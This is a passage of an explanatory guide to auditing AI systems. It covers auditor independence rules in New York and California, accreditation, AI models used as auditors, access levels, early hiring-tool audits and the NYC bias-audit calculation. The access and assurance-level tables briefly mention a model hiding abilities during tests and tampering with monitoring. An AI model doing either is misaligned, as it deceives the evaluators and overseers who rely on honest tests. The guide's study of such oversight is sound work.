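| Past work on the system | Bars an auditor that ever took part in using, developing or distributing the tool | Bars an audit of anything the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee |
| Employment ties | No employment relationship, during the audit, with the vendor or an employer that uses or wants to use the tool | No team member who held a job at the auditee in the past 12 months with a material role in the subject of the audit |
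| Financial interest | No direct or material indirect interest, during the audit, in the vendor or such an employer | General test only; reasonable pay for the audit is not by itself a conflict |
| Fee that depends on the result | General test only | General test only |
| Other business with the auditee | General test only, unless the work involved the tool | General test, which expressly includes business relationships |
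| Later employment | No clause | Individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit |
| Competence | No clause on skills | The team must together have the knowledge and skills the audit needs |
| Supervision | No register or license | State registry, misconduct reports and possible removal |

New York's rule is stricter about involvement with the tool itself. An audit firm that once used the tool to hire its own staff can never audit it. The rule also covers ties to employers that use the tool, so a material stake in one of the vendor's 200 customers could disqualify an auditor. But it does little to restrict people who change jobs. A manager at the vendor who never worked on the tool could resign and begin auditing it within days, unless someone successfully invoked the general test.

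California's rule covers more kinds of relationship but is more open to dispute over what would "reasonably" impair an auditor's judgment. Its 12-month clause refers only to the auditee. If the auditee is an employer, the clause doesn't cover an engineer who left the tool's vendor last month, though the general test might.

Earlier versions of the California bill barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final text lets an auditor accept a job the day after finishing, provided the two sides did not discuss it during the audit. Such a discussion would be difficult to prove. A buyer can restore the 12-month ban by contract.

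### California's registry of AI auditors

California's AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit".

That term means only an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems around an AI system or model that are "necessary for compliance with state law". It excludes voluntary audits and those a company needs only to comply with New York City rules. It probably excludes tests of what a model can do, unless they form part of an audit of legally required controls. The act also does not apply to audits required by other laws that take effect before its own dates. How many audits it covers may therefore depend on the audit duties California introduces later.

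Registration requires paperwork and an annual fee but no exam. The auditor lists the California laws it audits under and any accreditations it holds. It also files its standard procedure, which must state the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. It may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

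A registered auditor must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. Its report must give the scope, the results and the evidence behind them, and say whether the auditee followed its own safety protocols. It must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access. That disclosure is useful to outside readers, but the act requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least 10 years.

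Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the state attorney general. The auditor first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Audit firms may not stop their employees from reporting violations or retaliate against those who do. These protections matter because the agency has no duty to inspect auditors routinely, so it may learn of a bad audit only if an insider comes forward.

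Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but the act treats them as meeting its rules on reports, independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

The exemption spares accountants a second set of rules on subjects that their profession already regulates in detail. However, it also frees them from the clause requiring specialized expertise for the audit in question, leaving only the profession's general duty of competence, which predates frontier AI. In *Journal of Accountancy*'s *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the accountants' institute AICPA argues that accountants' credibility and skills make them well placed to audit AI, though the profession stands to gain the work.

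### Competence and accreditation

The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partner interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI auditing. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but not on how much of each they need. Few people have all three, so a buyer should assess the team that will do the work rather than the firm's best-known expert.

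Experience with one type of AI system also transfers less well to another than buyers might expect. One interviewee said the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with little supervision, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Organizations such as BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify individual auditors. Interviewees generally favored certification, but many thought their own organization should run it. One warned that some certificates "just look nice" and that it is hard to know which ones reflect real ability.

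*Accreditation* checks the body that issues certificates. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines whether a certifier is competent and impartial, and the certifier then examines companies. For AI, the main standard for certifiers is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It applies to bodies that certify companies under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for such certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes this as a new certification market.

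ISO's final draft of the standard bars a certifier from advising its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also bars the certifier from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The certifier may teach generic public courses and point out room for improvement, but may not recommend specific solutions.

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency they find. This helps the client, but the same auditor may have to judge a remedy it suggested the year before. The act bars auditors from reviewing work they materially designed, but it is unclear whether a detailed recommendation would count as material design.

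The ISO draft lists what a certifier's staff must know, including AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business. The certifier itself decides how deep that knowledge must be, so the strictness of the requirement in practice depends largely on how closely the accreditation body checks.

The resulting certificate covers only a company's *management system*, the policies, objectives and processes it uses to handle AI. It can show that a vendor has a process for dealing with bias, but not that the vendor's hiring tool selects women and men at similar rates or that a model's safeguards resist attack.

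A management certificate may not show that the process is good. An auditor interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that a company could meet some of the criteria by doing "the littlest amount" or "an enormous amount". ISO allows a management certificate to form part of a separate scheme for certifying products. A buyer that wants assurance about the tool should ask for an audit of it.

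### When AI tools do the auditing

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to test systems and read records. An outside firm with no ties to the developer could therefore use the developer's own model to carry out the audit, and that model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. "Substrate" here means the technical components a system depends on, such as its model, software tools and hosting.

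| Grade | Party: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the two systems share | Evidence: who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The audited system, which describes its own conduct |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or AI provider, which controls the logs |
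| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | The provider, but only before it commits the records to a log that outsiders witness |
| 3 | An outsider that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produces the records |

An auditor's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it uses the auditee's model and relies on the audited system's description of itself. An auditor that can't find out which model the auditee uses gets at most 1 for substrate. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the conclusion.

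Shared components matter because they can lead an AI auditor to miss the same faults as the system it audits. Suppose each misses a fraction *p* of faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share that escapes both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, 1% of faults escape both if the misses are unrelated, rising to 10% if they coincide completely, in which case the auditor catches nothing the system missed.

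Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. A group of *n* auditors is equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

In their model, an outside firm that uses the same model family as the auditee finds and reports 8.9% of the faults the audited system missed, for the type of fault the firm handles worst. The figure is 51.6% for an internal team with a different AI system and well-protected records. Both figures rest on assumptions rather than data from audits, including the assumption that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the auditee. The overall grade can also mislead, since the internal team falls short of the proposed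 minimum for high-risk systems but does better in the model than an audit that just meets it.

The three separate grades are still useful because a buyer who sees them will know to ask which AI model the auditor uses and who could have altered the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that New York's definition and ISO/IEC 42006 cover only the first column. They consider a conventional audit sufficient for a tool that only scores applications and leaves the decision to a human.

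### The shortage of auditors

Simple bias audits need someone who can handle data and calculate ratios, while frontier audits need much rarer skills. Illinois will require frontier audits every year from 2028. Trade groups including NetChoice opposed that law partly because certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* replies that the delay until 2028 leaves enough time to develop both.

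Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, are less confident, though they have a commercial interest because they founded a company that sells AI assurance. In their view, accounting firms know how to audit an organization against stated criteria but have not yet built expertise on frontier models into their methods. Specialist AI labs have that expertise, but they mostly test models rather than audit compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis believe the Illinois law rules out labs with these relationships, although Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a ban on financial interests, which an unpaid research relationship might not breach. Desai, whose firm also sells AI assurance, agrees that neither accountants nor technical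 evaluators automatically qualify to assess every part of an AI system.

The obvious short-term solution is to use joint teams in which specialists work under a lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills and would benefit from the income.

Liability may further reduce the supply of auditors. An audit firm is usually much smaller than the developer, and one lawsuit over an unwelcome finding could cost the firm far more than its fee. The firm might reasonably refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbors to protect auditors who follow best practice, provided that somebody remains liable when an audit misses a danger.

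The checks described above tend to weaken if a law requires audits before there are enough auditors. Buyers accept auditors who recently worked for the developer or have large conflicts of interest because nobody else is available, and auditors do less thorough work to keep up with demand. A developer that dislikes its auditor may have no one else to hire, and a mistake in one audit firm's method can affect most of the industry. A legislature can reduce these risks by phasing in the requirement, starting with the companies or claims that matter most.

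### Who supervises the auditors

The last check is whether anyone reviews the auditor's work. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI. The government would approve its standards, but it could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their credentials. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

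The oversight of financial auditors is an imperfect precedent. Williams argues in a law review article that the profession has repeatedly failed and that effective supervision "remains elusive" after 50 years of effort. The board that oversees these auditors is also exposed to politics. The Trump administration gave it new leadership in February 2026, and it is now resetting its priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). To limit this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint the new body's board members, and that many of them come from outside both the AI and audit industries.

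Such a body would need legislation, which could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public reviews of audit quality, including tests of whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A buyer can do something similar on a small scale by using the contract to require the auditor to keep its working papers and let a second firm repeat part of the work.

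## Setting the scope and securing access

An auditor can judge only what the contract lets it examine. Before work starts, the commissioning party should therefore settle in writing what the auditor will judge and what evidence it may see. If either is vague, the auditee can later present a narrow result as a broad one.

### Writing a scope statement

Vendors often describe audit results in terms that no auditor could check. In July 2025, the audit firm BABL AI reported on Harver's hiring platform. In text published with BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), Harver said that compliance with New York City's audit rules ensured that its tools were "fair and unbiased". "Fair" might mean that women and men advance at similar rates, or that the scores predict job performance equally well for both, and a tool can pass one of these tests while failing the other.

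A claim is ready for audit when two competent auditors with the same evidence would probably reach the same answer. Suppose one employer wants to check the claim that its hiring tool is fair. A scope statement could replace that claim with these details:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool advances women and men at similar rates |
| Version and configuration | Version 4.2, with a minimum score of 70 and no custom questions |
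| Use | Deciding which applicants for warehouse jobs get an interview |
| Affected population | Everyone who started the assessment, including those who gave up partway |
| Period | January 1 to December 31, 2025 |
| Criteria | The lower rate is at least 80% of the higher; no conclusion if either group has fewer than 50 people |
| Exclusions | Race, age and disability; whether scores predict job performance; decisions after the interview |
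| Evidence | All application records and scores, the log of settings, and interviews with the recruiters |

According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), HireVue treated a ratio above 80% in its own assessments as reassuring only with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. The 80% threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline for spotting possible discrimination. It needs a minimum sample because a few applicants can swing the ratio in a small group.

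An auditor's choice of which people to count can also hide a harm. HireVue found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it. An auditor who counts only completed assessments would miss any such difference.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state in the report whether they left each excluded item out because it didn't apply, because money ran out or because the company refused access. They also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, but remain free to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. Auditors can do both if they report the planned tests in full and label any later additions.

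### Two early hiring audits

HireVue and pymetrics both commissioned audits in 2020, before any law required them, and drew the scope very differently.

ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered only the use of ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored video answers and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability, then ranked the candidates. The employer interviewed those at the top, rejected those at the bottom and had a person review the rest. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA did not independently analyze HireVue's data or test its models, according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*.

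The exercise still found that the software, which set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, did so at different rates for different ethnic groups. This was mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these automatically, which closed the gap. ORCAA gives no figures on how those candidates then fared.

ORCAA wrote that its work was not a comprehensive audit and that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a difficult case. It also relied on HireVue to say which fixes were complete.

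HireVue (2021) then called the same case "a representative use case" in a press release. ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but HireVue replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", so a finding about one kind of assessment read like a finding about all of them. HireVue also left out ORCAA's statement that the audit was not comprehensive. Brookings concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. ORCAA's wording made this easier, since "work as advertised" is a broad conclusion to draw mainly from documents and interviews.

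The pymetrics audit had a narrower scope and gave the auditors more access. The company's software compared candidates' results on twelve online games with those of a client's successful employees. pymetrics said it released a model only if the model met the four-fifths rule for sex, race and ethnicity. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* describes how Wilson, Mislove and colleagues checked this claim in the summer of 2020. They read the source code and the records of seven models built for clients, including the full data for one. They also fed the software deliberately biased data to see whether it would release an unfair model, which it never did. They kept their methods secret from pymetrics, and watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the company used the code they had read.

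The researchers listed several large exclusions. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups, such as Black men. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, how pymetrics rechecked models already in use, or any process customized for a client. They also assumed that the material pymetrics gave them was representative, and the company drew most of the sample. The audit therefore showed that pymetrics' standard process tested its models properly before release, but not how real applicants fared afterwards.

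The researchers' public claims stayed close to what they had examined. Wilson and colleagues wrote that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the limits they had listed, and published the report without a section on model training that pymetrics wanted redacted. Brookings found this audit much more thorough than HireVue's, but noted that it gave no bias statistics for the finished models. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a later peer-reviewed paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has four of the auditors and four pymetrics employees as authors, which makes it harder to read as an outsider's account.

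Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditor-training organization ForHumanity, dismissed the HireVue and pymetrics audit reports as "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). That seems fair for the HireVue audit but too harsh for the pymetrics one, which had a stated criterion, direct evidence and a conclusion that followed from it.

### A model, a product, a deployment or an organization

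If the hiring tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, an auditor could examine that model, the vendor's tool, either company as a whole, or one employer's use of the tool. An audit of any one of these would miss some harms.

| Scope | What the auditor can establish | Harms the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the general model rates identical applications differently when only the name changes | Harm from the vendor's instructions, filters and scoring rules |
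| Product | Whether the tool treats groups differently in its standard settings | Harm from an employer's own settings, or in particular jobs |
| One deployment | What happened to one employer's applicants | The same fault at other employers; causes inside the tool; rare harms that a small sample doesn't show |
| Organization | Whether the company reliably finds and fixes faults | A particular fault that good procedures failed to catch; misuse by customers |

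Results for a model alone can understate or overstate the risk of the product built on it. Brundage and colleagues note that a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but still do harm inside an agent that uses many tools over a long period. A model with worrying abilities may also be fairly safe behind strong controls. Even a sound audit of the whole product goes out of date when the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool.

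A product audit also does not cover the customer's decisions. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) tells candidates to take challenges to the employer, which configures the platform and makes the final decision. Averaging results across employers can also hide harm. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications, which found that a tool can pass a bias audit overall while screening out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles.

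Brundage and colleagues consider the whole company the most important thing to audit at a frontier developer. A developer runs many models at once, and an internal tool may have wider permissions than the product everyone tests. The public product may be secure while the files containing the model are poorly protected, in which case a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* sets out a method that grades results as well as procedures, because an organization-wide audit can miss a biased result that careful procedures failed to prevent. Its research team tried the method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid. Those trials and six expert interviews gave encouraging but early evidence that the method finds real problems.

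An audit's scope should depend on the decision it will inform. An employer choosing a hiring tool needs an audit of the product, then an audit of how it uses the tool. An investor or regulator worried about a frontier developer needs an audit of the company.

Audits that follow a system across these boundaries are still immature. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 about how a system's parts work together or how the system works with its surroundings. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard.

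Most of these audits had no independent outside auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. The exact share with an outside auditor is uncertain because more than half of the documents did not clearly identify the auditor. Only about a quarter involved outside vendors, although vendors often hold the necessary evidence. Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where independent auditors must check how an aircraft's systems work together. Their searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so they would have missed recent commercial audits.

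Auditors may also lack access to components that the auditee doesn't control, such as models, data and services from other companies. For *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew up 43 requirements from earlier research on whether AI systems keep working when conditions change, and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover components from other companies. The researchers then added a 44th requirement, that an auditor should identify these components, assess what would happen if one failed or changed, and state how a lack of access to them limits the conclusion.

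The survey had already ended, so nobody rated the new requirement, but the researchers found support for it when they reread the earlier studies. The requirement is sensible even without that support, because an auditor can't promise that last month's results still hold if the hiring tool's vendor can't say when its supplier last changed the underlying model.

### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

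Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. *White-box* access adds the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers set during training). *Outside-the-box* access covers material around the model, such as code, data, documents and the company's own test results. Treating records separately from staff and documents is helpful because auditors use them to answer different questions.

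| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a fault exists, or that particular tests found none | How the system treated real people |
| Internal data and logs | What happened in the recorded cases; whether the company ran its tests as described | Anything missing from the records |
| Weights | How the model behaves after someone retrains it or removes its safeguards; whether it may be hiding abilities during tests | How people use its answers |
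| Staff and documents | Whether employees follow the written procedure, and who can overrule it | Whether the system's results are acceptable |

The access an auditor needs depends on the question, and more technical access isn't always more useful. An auditor checking whether a hiring tool rejected women unfairly would learn more from a year of complete records than from the model's weights. An auditor testing a claim that a model can't help anyone build a weapon needs a version with the safeguards off, to see how much the model could help if they failed.

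The contract should name the files, systems and people that the auditor may consult, and for how long. If privacy law or confidentiality rules something out, the contract should name a substitute. Brundage and colleagues add that the company should not keep the auditor's test questions or train on them without permission, since the model could then do well simply because it had seen them before. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as auditors in other fields do. The contract should protect the auditor's right to say so in the report.

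### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine time, access and confidence into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The level measures the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Main access | Confidence in the conclusion |
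|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a little internal information; key staff | Finds glaring faults; takes most company statements on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals; samples of logs; full safety documents; incident records; staff from several departments | Finds carelessness and selective reporting of tests; can miss deliberate concealment and faults outside the sample |
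| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including weights; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Finds most concealment; can miss sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing hardware; several separate audit teams; inspections at short notice | Holds even if the company tries hard to cheat; can miss entirely new ways of evading checks |

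In the paper's examples, an auditor at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at AAL-2 could report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon. They see AAL-4 as a possible way to verify an agreement between the United States and China. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the auditee would have to pay the auditor.

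The recommended minimum, an AAL-1 audit, fits poorly with Brundage and colleagues' case for auditing whole companies, because it covers one system and reveals little about the rest of the developer's work. They acknowledge that some other fields would not call it an audit. It is still a reasonable place to start, provided that nobody presents the result as an assessment of the whole company.

### Objections on cost, secrecy and security

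Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A leading developer can afford this, and it is less than Koivula and Tlaie propose that such a company pay into a common fund. A small vendor of hiring software could not afford it, but the levels were not designed for such vendors, and an auditor who has good records can check selection rates with far less work. Brundage and colleagues also accept lower assurance where a missed fault would do less damage.

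Companies also worry about trade secrets. Davis and colleagues reply that other industries have valuable secrets too and still open their systems to auditors. In the pymetrics audit, the researchers worked only inside a virtual computer that pymetrics had set up, but remained free to publish their findings. The drawback was the redacted section, which outsiders can't check. Secrets are harder to protect when an auditor works for several competing developers and could carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the practice of "clean teams" from company mergers, where the people who see confidential material take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

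Security is the most serious objection to sharing weights. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and every additional person with access adds risk. The usual answer is to have auditors work at the company's offices or through monitored devices. Another option is a secure enclave, protected hardware that lets the auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, security is a substantial reason to refuse the unrestricted access that AAL-3 requires, but a much weaker reason to withhold test logs or prevent staff interviews.

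Some companies refuse audits because they would rather not know about their models' faults. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, recalled in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem the company couldn't fix. She called this the most common reason she didn't get a job. A rejected applicant's lawyer may later find a fault that the company avoided looking for. But while audits remain voluntary, the companies with the most to fear are the most likely to refuse, so published audits probably make the market look better than it is.

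## Measuring a harm: how a New York bias audit is calculated

New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers in the city to use certain kinds of hiring software unless an independent auditor has conducted a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The council enacted the law in December 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The auditor must test the software for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice disadvantages one group even though it applies the same standard to everyone. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) turned that requirement into a calculation that needs little more than counting and division.

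### Which tools the law covers and what employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to give people a score, a category or a recommendation, if an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgment. DCWP's rule narrows this definition. A computer must have chosen the inputs and their weights, at least in part, which excludes a points system that a recruiter wrote by hand. The employer must also rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions.

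For the last possibility, DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives the example of recruiters choosing ten applicants to interview and software then removing those who are not a "good fit". The law would not cover an employer that gave the software's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, although the score could still decide the outcome of many applications.

The law applies to screening at any stage, not just to the final choice. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at least part-time in a New York office, remote jobs tied to such an office, and employment agencies in the city.

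Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown and, for each group, the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for six months after last using it.

The employer must tell applicants who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The employer is responsible for all these duties, even when the vendor arranges the audit.

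### Collecting the records

The auditor starts with *historical data*, the records of real people whom the tool has assessed. These may come from one employer or several, though an employer can rely on other companies' records only under certain conditions. DCWP does not require the employers to have hired for the same type of job, so warehouse workers and accountants can appear in the same table. If the data is limited to one region or period, the audit should include the reason.

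If there are too few records for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use *test data*, meaning data from any other source. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where the data came from and why the auditor used it. The auditor therefore decides whether there are enough records and which test data to use if there aren't.

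The auditor then sorts people by sex and by race and ethnicity, using the categories of the EEO-1, a form on which large employers have reported the makeup of their workforce to the federal government. The auditor counts people whose category is unknown separately and leaves them out of the ratios. The auditor may not infer someone's race, whether from a name or with software.

That ban prevents wrong guesses but can exclude most applicants from the calculation. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored worldwide. Race was missing for 60% of the applicants and gender for 52%. Ratios for the remaining applicants could mislead if those who disclose their race fare differently from those who don't.

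### Computing rates and ratios

If the tool selects people to move forward, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate* by dividing the number selected by the number who applied. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, whose own ratio is therefore always 1. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. If the tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type.

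DCWP's rule includes a worked example of a tool that screens resumes, with records from several employers. These are some of its results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.000 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
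| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Women and men advance at almost the same rate, but the rates for some of the combined groups differ widely. An audit of sex alone would not show that Black men advance at a lower rate than Black women.

The example leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If just two of them were Black men who were rejected, counting them would lower the ratio for Black men from 0.806 to 0.798.

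The official example gives inconsistent figures for Hispanic applicants. Its race table lists 408, of whom the tool selected 204, for a ratio of 0.97. Its table of combined groups lists 395, of whom the tool selected 172, which would give a ratio of 0.84. The race table is probably wrong, because the combined groups add up to the same totals as the table for men and women. Someone who read only the race table would conclude that Hispanic applicants did nearly as well as white applicants.

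An impact ratio can also look reassuring when nearly everyone passes. Suppose a screening test passes 98% of men and 92% of women. The ratio is 0.94, but the test rejects women four times as often as men.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

New York's rule sets no passing score, so readers usually borrow the 0.8 threshold from the federal four-fifths rule. In the worked example, Black men are just above that threshold at 0.806 and Native American women are just below it at 0.789, but the evidence of a real difference is much stronger for Black men.

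A standard test of whether chance could explain a gap is to calculate

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. If the true rates were equal, *z* would reach 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time.

For white and Black men, *p* is 310 out of 638, or 48.6%. The gap is 10.1 percentage points and *z* is about 2.5. A gap that large would happen by chance between 1% and 2% of the time. For Native American women the gap is slightly larger, at 11.0 points, but *z* is only 0.9. The group had 17 women, so one more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.789 to 0.90.

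A significance test indicates whether a gap is likely to be real, but it can't replace the ratio as a measure of the gap's size. In a large enough sample, even a trivial gap is significant. For the example's men and women, *z* is 0.5. With 100 times as many applicants and the same selection rates, *z* would be 5.0, but the ratio would still be 0.979.

Bommasani and colleagues count a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96, following federal guidance. This avoids flagging a disparity that involves 17 people. But it also finds no adverse impact on Black men, though about 23 more of them would have advanced at the white men's rate. Readers can see this for themselves if the auditor reports both the ratio and *z*.

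Testing many groups also makes it likely that a few will look significant by chance. The worked example has 14 combined groups, so the auditor compares 13 of them with the most selected one. A strict correction for 13 comparisons would raise the threshold for *z* from 1.96 to about 2.9, and the result for Black men would no longer count as significant. When Bommasani and colleagues applied a milder correction to 772 positions, the share with adverse impact against Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. The choice of correction can change the conclusion, so the auditor should register it in advance with the other measures.

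The four-fifths rule has lost its official status. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's regulations on validation studies, which check whether a hiring test is related to the job, were unlawful.

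The EEOC then approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2–1 on December 8 and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under federal law. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) had already reported that employers could still be liable after the June opinion, which lacks the force of law.

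New York's formula doesn't use the 0.8 threshold, so the calculation still works, but its categories are more open to challenge. The city's law and rule define them as the ones employers must report on the EEO-1, and the EEOC voted on the same day to end that reporting, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). An employer could argue that the definition no longer refers to anything. The city could point to the worked examples in its rule, which list every category, or write the list into the definition.

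### Groups under 2% of the data

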